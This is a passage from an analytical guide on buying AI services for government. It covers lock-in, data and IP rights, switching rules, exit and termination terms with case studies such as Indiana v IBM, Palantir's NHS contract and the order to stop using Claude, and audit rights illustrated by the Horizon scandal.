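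Microsoft's OneGov agreement covers a wider range of software. Agencies had until September 2026 to opt in, according to GSA's announcement. They could use Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, free for up to a year and get discounts on some other products for up to 36 months.

### The case for the offers, and the warnings

GSA mainly argues that agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase. According to GSA, the AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools and saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee. The savings figure presumably compares the offers with commercial prices. Many agencies would not have bought licences for all their staff at those prices, so the true saving is probably smaller. A $1 trial does let an agency find out which tasks AI can help with, and an agency that tries several tools at once is less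 likely to depend on any one of them.

Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argues that separate purchases by dozens of agencies waste the government's bargaining power. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, believes the government has already lost that power because of the discounts. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports both arguments. Tillipman expects habit to be a bigger obstacle to switching than technical barriers, because staff will have built months of work around one product. She advises negotiating renewal terms before that happens. She also points to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which warns against "buying-in", or bidding below cost and planning to recover the loss later.

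Microsoft has already followed a free offer to government with higher charges. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the company pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a free security upgrade. ProPublica found that agencies that installed the upgrade would have trouble switching to a competitor after the trial, which left them little choice but to pay for a more expensive subscription. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only goal was to meet an urgent government request for better security. The upgrade may well have both improved security and increased lock-in.

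The OneGov renewals are not yet evidence that suppliers charge locked-in agencies extra. An agency that paid $1 last year may now pay millions, but $1 was never a sustainable price. A better test is to compare what existing and new customers pay. OpenAI gives the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, which could not use the earlier federal offer, so there is no apparent sign that federal agencies are paying more because they started early.

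The risk is greater at the end of 2028. Suppose an agency has 50,000 users who each use $10 worth of tokens a month at standard prices. It now pays $3 million a year. If OpenAI returned to its standard terms, the same use would cost $15 million a year, with $6 million for tokens and $9 million for licence fees. A percentage discount also doesn't protect the agency if use rises or the standard price goes up.

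Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to justify renewal prices with figures on usage and running costs. Such figures would help, but a supplier can still charge a locked-in customer more than its costs justify. The agency also needs a rival offer, or a renewal option with the price already fixed. The OpenAI and Anthropic discounts expire within about a month of each other, so an agency that has tested both products can ask the two companies to compete.

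### What makes an AI service hard to leave

A contract can easily deal with only some causes of dependence on a supplier. The table gives the most useful contractual right for each cause.

| Source of dependence | What to secure at signing | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of questions, answers and corrections | Export at any time in an open format | Yes |
| Prompts, the written instructions given to the model | Ownership and a copy of every version | The text does, but another model may respond differently |
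| Test cases and past results | Ownership, with limits on the supplier's use | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights | Ownership of the training examples, and a copy of the weights where possible | Usually not from a closed model |
| Search index | The original documents, their labels and the rules for dividing them | The documents do, but the index needs rebuilding |
| Connections to other systems | Rights to custom code, and standard, documented interfaces | Partly |
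| Staff habits | Training that teaches the task as well as the product | Hardly at all |
| Security approval | Security documents, and help with approving a second product | No, because each product needs its own |

A department can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the department's work, such as 20,000 past claims with the correct decisions. This changes some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or adds a small set of new ones. A contract could give the department ownership of the new weights, but with a closed model they are of little use, because they work only with the original model, which the developer keeps on its own or its partners' computers. The department can use the 20,000 examples to train another model elsewhere, so it should make sure that it owns them, including any corrections the supplier's staff made.

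A search index has a similar limit but is much cheaper to replace. Many AI systems find relevant documents by turning each passage into a long list of numbers and finding the lists most similar to the question's. A different model produces different numbers, so the old index won't work with it. If the department has ten million pages of 500 tokens each, and a new supplier charges 10 cents per million tokens, a new index will cost $500, far less than testing whether the new search works as well.

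Prompts are easy to copy, but a buyer can easily overlook them. An integrator may spend months working out how to make a model ask for missing evidence or recognise an unusual form, and then treat those instructions as a trade secret. The buyer should settle who owns them before the work begins. Good test cases are probably even more valuable, because the buyer can use them to measure how much quality it would lose by switching to each competing model.

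A contract cannot transfer staff habits to a new supplier's product, but a department can limit its staff's reliance on one product. For instance, it might have a tenth of its staff use a second product and keep templates for common tasks outside both products.

### Data and intellectual property rights

Federal buyers find these rights hard to write into contracts. Officials from GSA and four departments told GAO that protecting government data and intellectual property was one of their main difficulties in buying AI.

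Vought's memorandum M-25-22 deals with lock-in at several points. It tells agencies to pay attention to data portability and to interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange information and work together. It explains interoperability in terms of open data formats and standard interfaces, without obscure proprietary technology or licences. Each agency must also have a process for handling data and intellectual property rights. According to Vought, that process should cover:

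- licences broad enough for the intended use, so that the agency does not become locked in;
- continued access to the components needed to run and monitor the system, for as long as the agency needs them;
- limits on the agency data that a supplier may collect and keep;
- a permanent ban on using non-public agency data, or the system's answers, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

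The memorandum also encourages agencies to look for lock-in during product demonstrations, before they choose a supplier. In a useful demonstration, each bidder would export a sample of records and prompts, and someone else would load them into another system. The contract needs to be just as specific, because an agency that writes only "data must be portable" may get its records back as unsorted scanned pages.

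The ban on training protects privacy and also affects competition. If a supplier can train its commercial models on a department's claims, the models may improve at that department's work in ways rivals cannot match, making it harder each year for the department to switch supplier. A supplier may offer a lower price in return for the right to train. The memorandum allows an agency to agree, but the agency should compare the discount with the bargaining power it would give up.

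The June draft of GSA's AI clause gave the government ownership of all its data and of custom developments, and barred suppliers from using government data for model training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. Crowell & Moring noted that the draft also protected "Background Data", meaning material the contractor already had. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final version broadened this category to include proprietary content, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that the supplier developed before the contract or independently of it. GSA also excluded system-generated technical information from its definition of outputs.

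The protection for Background Data is reasonable, because few companies would bid if they had to hand over their existing products. But the parties could still dispute who owns work that mixes old and new material. If an integrator adapts a prompt it wrote for another customer, the original may count as its own property and the adaptation as a custom development. The contract should list the prompts, code, test cases and other materials that the department needs, with the owner of each, and give the department a permanent licence to use any supplier material built into them. The licence should allow a replacement supplier to use that material on the department's behalf.

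The final clause also defines "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the definition, which closely follows a test she had proposed to GSA. These records also matter at renewal, because a supplier that knows which offices use its tool every hour also knows which ones would struggle most to leave. The department should keep its own copy of the usage records so that it can describe the work accurately to rival bidders.

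### Switching rights in the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives public bodies the same rights as other customers to switch suppliers of "data processing services". The term broadly means cloud computing and software that customers use over the internet, so it probably covers a hosted chatbot or metered access to a model. American federal buyers generally have to write a right to switch into their contracts.

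Under the Act, a supplier can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, but it can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, a supplier may charge no more than its own costs for the move. After that date, it may not charge for switching.

The ban on charges does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a buyer that agrees to a large penalty can still find it too expensive to leave. The ban also does not apply to services built mainly for one customer and not sold widely, which would include many integrators' claims systems. Before signing, the supplier must tell such a customer which rules do not apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some customised services under contracts signed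 by 12 September 2025. A buyer with an older contract should check whether the proposal affects it.

The customer's right to export data covers what it put into the service and what the service produced for it, but not the supplier's trade secrets or intellectual property, so it probably does not cover a closed model's fine-tuned weights. The Act also does not address staff habits or the cost of testing a new model. In the earlier example, a ban on switching charges would not reduce the $20 million, because all of it was the department's own expense.

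### What portability costs

Suppliers charge more for contracts that are easier to leave. Part of the increase pays for work such as building and documenting standard interfaces. The rest is the loss of an introductory discount, because a supplier that can't expect to charge a premium at renewal has less reason to bid low. A department that compares only first-year prices will therefore tend to choose the contract that is hardest to leave.

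Unusual terms can also put suppliers off. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies commenting on the June draft of GSA's clause warned that they might have to pursue government work outside GSA's contracts. Palantir called the obligations incompatible with normal commercial practice. These companies had an interest in weaker terms, but if the terms leave only one bidder, the buyer loses its bargaining power before the contract starts.

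Whether portability is worth the money depends on the size of the service. Suppose the department with 50,000 users requires standard interfaces, which reduce the cost of rebuilding its connections from $8 million to $2 million. It also approves a second supplier in advance, which cuts another $1.5 million from the cost of switching later. The total switching cost falls from $20 million to $12.5 million, and the largest premium its supplier can charge falls from $100 to $62.50 per user a year. That saves the department up to $7.5 million over the renewal.

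If the interfaces add $2 million to the bids, the advance approval costs $1.5 million, and testing the second supplier costs $500,000 a year for four years, the department spends $5.5 million. On price alone, it gains only if its supplier would otherwise have charged nearly three-quarters of the largest possible premium. Protection against a failed supplier and the chance to move to a better model may still justify the expense. An office with 200 users would be better off with a standard short-term licence.

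Portability can also mean giving up good features. A developer's built-in tools for searching documents or running agents often work only with its own models, and a department that insists on features that every supplier offers may get a noticeably worse service. If such a tool saves each of the 50,000 staff ten minutes a week for 48 weeks a year, and their time is valued at $50 an hour, it is worth $20 million a year. Refusing it to avoid a one-time switching cost of the same size would be foolish. The department should use the tool, estimate what replacing it would cost, and include that figure in its estimated switching cost.

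Some protections cost very little and belong in almost every contract. They include regular exports of records, copies of prompts, ownership of test cases, and a renewal price agreed at the start. Approving a second supplier in advance makes sense only for services that the department could not go without for a few weeks.

### Open-weight models and gateways

A department can reduce its dependence on one developer by choosing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the model is fine-tuned for the department, the department can take that version to a new supplier, provided the licence allows it and the contract gives the department a copy. In a July 2026 letter quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, more than 230 companies argued that open-weight models help users avoid being locked in to a single provider. Many of the signatories,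 including Nvidia, which sells the chips these models run on, stand to gain from their wider use, but the technical point is correct.

Running such a model can be expensive. At $30 an hour, the price used earlier for reserved capacity, one server costs about $263,000 a year. A backup server and $400,000 for staff bring the total to about $926,000, which is poor value for a department with a token bill of $300,000. The department could instead rent the model from a hosting company. Several companies may host the same popular model, so the department can change host without retraining the model or rewriting its prompts.

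GSA's final clause makes open-weight models slightly harder for federal contractors to use than fully open ones. As Will reported, contractors do not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the publishers of fully open models, which are released with their code and training data as well as their weights. This exception does not cover models released with only their weights. An agency that wants an open-weight model should ask bidders early how they will meet the foreign-control requirements.

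The alternative is a multi-supplier gateway, software that connects the department's systems to several companies' models. The department sends every request in one format, and the gateway converts it for the chosen model. GSA runs one called USAi, charging agencies a platform fee and passing on the cost of usage. A gateway keeps the best closed models available and gives the buyer its own record of what each model costs. It removes much of the work of rebuilding connections when the department changes models, but the department still has to test each prompt on the new model, and staff have to adjust to it.

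On 27 February 2026, GSA announced it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from its main catalogue of contracts, after President Trump directed agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA restored access. During that month, an agency that could use a gateway to send the same requests to another company's model was in a much better position than one that had built everything around Claude. But with a government-wide gateway, one decision can remove a model for every agency that relies on it.

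The gateway itself can become hard to leave, especially if its owner stores the department's prompts and records in a private format. It can also fail. Christopher Steven Marcum, a former White House policy official, argues in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that a recent Microsoft outage showed the dangers of lock-in. An open-weight model on one company's servers would also stop working if those servers failed, so a critical service needs a second host as well as a second model.

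For most departments, a gateway with two tested models is the more practical choice. An open-weight model makes more sense where the department has invested heavily in fine-tuning or must be able to keep one version running for years. It can also be one of the two models behind the gateway. In either case, the department should run a few hundred of its own cases through the backup model every six months and whenever the main model changes. If the backup gets too many wrong, the department still has time to improve the prompts or find another model before it negotiates the renewal.

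## Ending the contract and handing over the service

A buyer that owns its records, prompts and test cases still needs a legal way to end the contract and enough time to use it. The main ways of stopping a service differ in what the buyer must prove and pay.

| | When the buyer can use it | What the buyer usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for fault | After a serious breach, often once the supplier has had a chance to put it right | Only for work it has accepted, and it can claim the extra cost of a replacement |
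| Termination for convenience | At any time, with notice | For work done and the supplier's reasonable costs of stopping, but not for future profits |
| Break clause | On a date fixed in the contract, with notice | Whatever the contract states, which may be nothing beyond the work done |
| Suspension | Whenever the contract allows, with the option of restarting | Often the full fixed fee, unless the contract stops it |

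Suppose a department wants to leave a contract that has two years left. Stopping would cost the supplier £500,000 in unavoidable expenses and £1.2 million in expected profit. If the department leaves for convenience, it pays the £500,000. If it proves the supplier was at fault, it pays neither sum and might recover £1 million towards a more expensive replacement. If it alleges fault, fails to prove it and has no right to leave for convenience, it could owe £1.7 million plus legal costs.

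US federal agencies run less risk when they terminate a contract for fault, because their standard terms for commercial services convert the termination to one for convenience if it was unjustified. Other buyers should ask for the same term.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise what its governor, Mitch Daniels, had called "America's worst welfare system". People would apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker at a county office. The state supreme court's ruling in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016) shows how hard it can be to prove that a service has failed.

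The contract ran to more than 160 pages and had 44 attachments. It listed eight standards for judging IBM's work, including keeping to schedule and the state's satisfaction. IBM also had to pay set sums for processing errors, late decisions and missed milestones, and for some federal penalties. But the payments for processing errors would begin only when the new system was running in all 92 counties, and it never reached all of them.

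In the 12 pilot counties, the call centre struggled and decisions were late from the start. The state extended the system to 59 counties anyway. A recession more than doubled unemployment, floods interrupted the work, and a new state health insurance plan brought far more applications than the state had forecast. Even so, in October 2008 a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey.

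Five months later, the agency's new head sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits and letters that never arrived. Federal officials reported that people were losing benefits they should have kept. IBM agreed to a corrective plan in July 2009, but by September decisions were no faster. In October the state, which had by then paid IBM about $437 million, gave notice that it was terminating the contract for fault. The state and IBM sued each other in May 2010.

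| Year | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Trial court | No material breach; the state owes IBM $52 million |
| 2014 | Court of Appeals | Material breach |
| 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court | Material breach, but for different reasons |
| 2017 | Trial court | IBM owes the state $128 million, less at least $49.5 million that the state owes IBM |
| 2019 | Indiana Supreme Court | Upholds the damages and settles the date from which interest runs |

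"Neither party deserves to win this case," the trial judge said in 2012, according to Law360 (2012). The judge accepted that IBM had consistently missed its timeliness targets. But IBM had paid the agreed sums for missing them, and the state had benefited from less fraud, lower running costs and more welfare recipients in work.

The Court of Appeals looked at the purpose of the contract. Its chief judge wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, that "the heart of this contract was to provide services to the poor" in line with federal law, and that IBM had failed to do this. The supreme court agreed that IBM was at fault but relied on the contract's own standards. The contract listed policy objectives but provided that they could not add to IBM's obligations. IBM's repeated failures were together serious enough to justify termination, though no single failure was.

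The supreme court also rejected most of IBM's excuses. IBM's payments for missed targets did not excuse its failures, because the contract kept the state's right to terminate. IBM could not blame the recession or the floods, because it had not used the contract's procedures for reporting them.

Proving fault saved the state some money because IBM lost its claim to deferred fees. But the state still owed $40 million for taking over IBM's subcontracts and $9.5 million for equipment it kept. Subtracting these sums from the $128 million reported by the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) leaves roughly $78 million due to the state, before interest and some smaller amounts owed to IBM. One justice dissented from part of the final ruling, over whether the more expensive system that replaced IBM's was essentially the same as the one IBM had promised (Indiana Courts, 2019). The litigation ended in October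 2019, ten years after the state gave notice.

### Defining failure in advance

Indiana had to persuade judges to add up dozens of failures and weigh them against everything that had gone well. A contract can avoid much of this argument by making serious harm to the service's purpose a ground for termination, however well the supplier does on other measures. The purpose of a benefits service is to pay eligible people the right amount on time, so a department might reserve the right to terminate for fault if:

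- more than 7 percent of decisions are wrong in two quarterly samples in a row;
- more than 10 percent of applications miss the legal deadline in any three months out of six;
- one fault wrongly stops payments to more than 500 people, and the supplier does not restore them within five days.

The first of these triggers allows for chance variation in the samples. With samples of 1,825 cases, a supplier whose true error rate is 6 percent will have a measured rate above 7 percent in about one of every 28 quarters, but the chance of this happening in both of two given quarters is less than 1 in 700. If the true rate is 8 percent, the department will be able to terminate after two quarters nearly nine times in ten.

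These triggers should apply from the first live case, not from the end of the rollout. The contract should also require the supplier to be able to handle a set volume, such as 25 percent above forecast, so that it cannot use a recession as an excuse for poor performance. Deductions from payment must not remove the buyer's right to terminate. The buyer should also keep a general right to terminate for serious breach, because no list of triggers will cover every failure.

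### When a replacement takes longer than the notice period

A right to terminate is worth little if the buyer cannot run the service without the supplier. The time without a working system is:

gap = replacement time − notice period − further period of service

Suppose a department can end its claims-review contract on 90 days' notice, but needs nine months to buy a replacement, three to get security approval, four to connect the system to its records and two to run it alongside the old one. If it gives notice first, it will have no system for 15 months. During that time 1.25 million claims will arrive. At 20 minutes each, people would need about 417,000 hours to review them, which would take 208 full-time staff the whole 15 months. The supplier can work this out too, so it has little reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

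The department can close the gap by starting to buy a replacement 15 months before it gives notice, or by requiring the old supplier to continue at the same price for up to 15 months afterwards. A tested backup model may shorten the replacement time to weeks.

### Palantir and the NHS

The NHS in England faced this problem with its Federated Data Platform, software that connects records held in different hospital systems. A group of companies led by the American firm Palantir runs it under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the contract's "break clause" is really an option not to extend it after the first three years, which end in March 2027. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it did not want to extend the contract.

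Two parliamentary committees recommended against extending Palantir's NHS contract, and campaigners objected to the company's politics, the evidence for the platform's benefits and the risk of lock-in. Digital Health News' *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026) reports that Palantir's UK head said using the break clause would "harm patient care". Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that a government review had concluded changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive.

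On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government will start buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

The campaign group Foxglove disputed the review's reasoning before the decision. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) points out that Palantir must support the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. A health minister had also told Parliament that the contract requires Palantir to help plan a new purchase and move to another system (Smyth, 2025, *NHS*).

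Foxglove is right that the NHS did not need a new supplier by March 2027. Twenty-four months of support would have lasted until March 2029, when the extension also ends. Ending the contract would have made Palantir's departure more certain, but it would have given the company less reason to improve the platform in the meantime. To choose a new supplier by March 2027, the government would have needed to start its 18-month procurement by September 2025.

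The new timetable is also tight. If the purchase starts in July 2027, it will finish at the end of 2028, leaving about three months to move. If it starts in October, it will finish around the time the contract ends. The original contract allowed further one-year extensions up to March 2031, according to Digital Health News' *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review*, so Palantir may reasonably expect another extension.

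A statement signed by the Doctors' Association UK, which opposes Palantir's role, calls for an exit plan now rather than after the NHS has chosen a new supplier (DAUK's *Palantir*, 2026). Planning this early is sensible because most of the work does not depend on who the next supplier is.

### An exit plan in order

An exit plan starts with an inventory of everything a new supplier would need, including records, prompts, code, test cases, licences and subcontracts. For each item, the inventory should list the owner, the location and how to get a copy. It should also list every system that sends requests to the AI service, because someone will have to redirect those requests. The supplier should update the inventory every quarter.

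The two systems then run in parallel, with the new one handling copies of real cases while the old one still makes the decisions. The new system can then take over 5 percent of live cases, then 25 percent, then all of them. If each system costs £4 million a year, two months of parallel running adds about £670,000, so the department should budget for it from the start.

An AI service may depend on a few engineers who know why the system works as it does. In Britain, employment law often transfers staff assigned to a service to the new supplier on their existing terms, while the US has no general equivalent. The contract should require an early list of the roles involved. It should also bar the supplier from moving key people to other work in the last six months and from preventing them from joining its successor. Taking over subcontracts cost Indiana $40 million, so the contract should fix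 that price too.

The old supplier will have to answer questions and help move the service, so its bid should include a daily rate for this work. At £900 a day, 150 days would cost £135,000. Without an agreed rate, the supplier could ask for much more, because each month of delay costs the department another £333,000 for the old service. The supplier receives that money, so the contract should cut the monthly fee if the supplier causes the delay.

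The supplier then returns the data, including unfinished cases and the evidence behind past decisions that people may still appeal. The department should load everything into another system and compare the number of records before it accepts the handover. The supplier should delete its copies only after that, including backups and any copies held by subcontractors. It should then give the department a signed list of what was deleted, where and when.

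The department should rehearse the whole plan before the service goes live. It could give the materials to a team that did not build the system and ask it to process 200 old cases using another model. If the team finds that several prompts are missing and needs ten weeks, the plan is incomplete and eight weeks' notice is too short. The department should hold back the last set-up payment until a rehearsal succeeds, and repeat the exercise every year.

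### Suspension, costs and deletion under the GSA clause

GSA's AI clause gives American agencies some of these rights. It lets them suspend a language model at any time, whereas the June draft, as Will reported, allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem. Agencies should add a term stopping all the supplier's fees during a suspension, as with guaranteed minimums.

If an agency terminates for fault, it may also charge the contractor for decommissioning, the work of taking the system out of service. The March draft set no limit on this charge. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft allowed the charge only after the government gave written notice of the problem and the contractor failed to fix it. The final clause caps the charge at 25 percent of the affected order.

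The cap can leave the agency with most of the cost of moving. The department with 50,000 users in an earlier example would pay $10 million a year for its service and $20 million to replace it. With a one-year order, it could recover at most $2.5 million, even if the whole $20 million counted as decommissioning, which is unlikely. A four-year order would raise the cap to $10 million, but committing for that long is a lot to give up for better compensation.

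When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including copies and backups. The clause, as quoted by Zava, covers "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" (embeddings are lists of numbers used to search documents). The contractor must record the deletion in writing, and Zava advises agreeing on the record's format before signing.

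Deletion protects confidential data, but deleting too early can destroy something the agency needs, such as a fine-tuned open-weight model that a new supplier could run. The clause lets the agency give other instructions in writing, so the agency should tell the contractor to keep the weights and indexes until the new system has passed its tests.

### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using a supplier much faster than most exit plans assume. Anthropic had held a two-year agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, since July 2025. Its terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a supplier should have no veto over the department.

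Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic called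 this a contradiction, and the requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a security risk. But a department that depends on a system needs a transition period, whatever it thinks of the supplier.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

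Civilian agencies that bought Claude through GSA regained access to it within about a month. The Pentagon's task was harder because contractors had built Claude into their products or used it to develop them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use. An up-to-date inventory of those uses would have made the examination much quicker.

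Security approval was another obstacle. Anthropic's top-secret clearance had taken 18 months, but the Pentagon gave staff six months to remove its products, so for the most sensitive work it needed replacements that already had clearance. The removal deadline was 2 September. More than three weeks later, Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, wrote that the appeals ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude, which suggests it had not finished.

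A buyer and a supplier can avoid some of this by agreeing on permitted uses before they sign. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) explains that GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to allow use for any lawful government purpose. The June draft limited use to the work described in the contract. The contract should also require the supplier to continue the service during a handover, even if the two sides are in dispute.

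### Easy exit and the supplier's investment

A supplier that could lose its contract at any time has less reason to invest in the work. ACT (2026), a trade group for software companies, told GSA that the risk of arbitrary termination and the charge for decommissioning would make government contracts look unstable and deter small businesses. ACT was arguing for its members' interests, but its concern fits Hart and colleagues' model, in which a contractor invests too little when it cannot count on keeping the benefit. GSA later removed much of the wording ACT objected to.

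In the earlier three-year example, the supplier spent $6 million on set-up and expected to recover it from the price of $5 a review. If the department leaves after a year, the supplier will not have recovered $4 million of that. If the supplier thinks there is a one-in-four chance of this, it would need to charge about 40 cents more per review to cover the risk. A department that stays all three years would then pay $1.2 million extra for the right to leave early.

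The contract could instead promise to pay the unrecovered part of the set-up cost, which would fall from $6 million at the start to $4 million after one year, $2 million after two and nothing after three. A supplier that loses the contract after a year would still make $1 million, a third of the profit it expected over three years. The bid should list the set-up costs that this payment covers, with a maximum for each, so that the supplier cannot add general product development or lost profit later.

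But a $4 million bill would make the department reluctant to leave. It would also give both sides a reason to dispute who was at fault, since the department would owe nothing for set-up if it could prove a serious breach. The earlier option, paying for set-up directly and then $3 a review, is usually better. The supplier still makes $1 million if the department leaves after a year, but the department has no set-up bill left to pay when deciding whether to leave.

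## Securing audit rights that can be used

Deductions, clawbacks and termination for fault all depend on the buyer finding out what the supplier did. An audit right lets the buyer inspect records, test the system or check the bill. Long contracts often include one, but it may be too narrow, slow or expensive to use, and some buyers never try.

### Four things to inspect

A buyer may need to inspect the bill, an individual decision, the system's general behaviour, or the supplier's costs and subcontractors. A clause that only lets the buyer "inspect relevant records" leaves room for dispute over which records are relevant each time. The table lists suggested terms for a service that decides benefit claims. No single American, British or European rule sets all of them.

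| What to inspect | Records needed | Keep for | Who may look | How fast | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Every charge, with its case number, model and token counts | Six years after payment | Buyer, state auditor | With each invoice | Supplier |
| Individual decision | Evidence, prompts, model version, settings, steps taken, answer, human changes | Ten years, or longer if a dispute is open | Buyer, claimant, courts, state auditor | Five working days, or one if payments have stopped | Supplier |
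| System's behaviour | Access for testing, change log, list of known faults, past test results | Ten years after the service ends | Buyer, independent testers, courts, state auditor | Any time for tests, one day for fault records | Supplier for access, buyer for testers |
| Costs and subcontractors | Subcontractors' names, duties and terms, and cost records where the price depends on them | Six years after the final payment | Independent accountant, state auditor, courts | 20 working days | Buyer, unless the audit finds an overcharge above 2 percent |

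The supplier should include the cost of access in its bid, because a separate charge for each request discourages the buyer from asking. Suppose it costs a supplier £2 to retrieve a case file, but the contract lets it charge £200. A department that suspects a fault in 5,000 decisions would have to spend £1 million to check them all, so it will probably check only a few.

Better still, the supplier can copy every record to storage the buyer controls on the day the record is made. The buyer then doesn't have to request records, wait for them or pay the supplier for them. If there are a million cases a year, each with five megabytes of scanned evidence and logs, a year's records fill five terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about $1,200 a year. The buyer should also protect all this personal information by encrypting the files, logging who opens them and deleting them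 on the agreed date, which costs more than the storage.

A buyer needs to see the supplier's costs if it repays them, shares savings with the supplier or has promised to cover unrecovered set-up spending. It does not need to see them if several companies competed for a fixed-price contract, and demanding the winner's accounts in that case will only put bidders off. Under any contract, the buyer needs to know which subcontractors handle its data and whose model the service uses.

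The contract needs to mention token counts specifically. The June draft of GSA's AI clause treated logs as government data but excluded token counts that reveal nothing about the government's work, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The final version kept a similar exclusion, so an agency that pays by the token could own its conversations with a model but have no right to the token counts used to calculate its bill.

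### Horizon and Fujitsu's records

The most serious warning comes from the Post Office, a company owned by the British government. From 1999 it ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, and faults in Horizon made it look as though money was missing. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). The Post Office itself brought many of the prosecutions. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By October 2026, 87 percent of compensation claims had been settled and total compensation had passed £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026).

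For most of this period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. A postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore needed records that only Fujitsu held.

The Post Office did have a right to those records. In written submissions to the inquiry, Fujitsu (2024) set out how the terms changed. The 1999 contract required Fujitsu to keep an audit trail and provide data that a court could accept, but not to supply witnesses. From the end of 2002, the Post Office could send Fujitsu "audit record queries", and Fujitsu would extract the transactions. On request, it would also analyse fault logs and write witness statements, up to a maximum number of queries a year. Fujitsu charged no fee per query, but it could raise its annual charge if the Post Office wanted a higher maximum. Any support above the limits required a separate agreement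 each time.

Several Post Office witnesses told the inquiry that these limits had affected their investigations. Fujitsu replied that the Post Office had agreed to the limits and could have renegotiated them. Fujitsu has an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but the inquiry's case studies give it some support, since the Post Office apparently obtained no audit data from Fujitsu in eight of them. A cap might lead an organisation to ration its queries, but it hardly explains making none before taking someone to court.

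In 2014 the two companies agreed much broader terms covering event logs, helpdesk calls and technical reports, for which Fujitsu could charge its reasonable extra costs. By then most of the wrongful convictions had happened.

### Incomplete data

When the Post Office did ask for data, it could not be sure of getting all of it. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), written by a director of the company, gives the fullest account. Fujitsu has traced about 2,400 queries since November 2002 but has not been able to check the reliability of every response. It found that staff had left out some records by mistake, that some reports had not shown duplicate transactions, and that a faulty filter had returned one day less data than requested.

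The contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete, but data could still be lost by accident. In May 2001, while answering a query, Fujitsu discovered that six days of data from the previous August were missing. It had kept copies at two sites, but one tape was unreadable, and a courier then lost it. Specialists could recover only about 85 percent of the other. Fujitsu eventually filled in all but one day from other archives. Nobody had noticed the gap for nine months, so a buyer should regularly ask for old records and check that they are complete.

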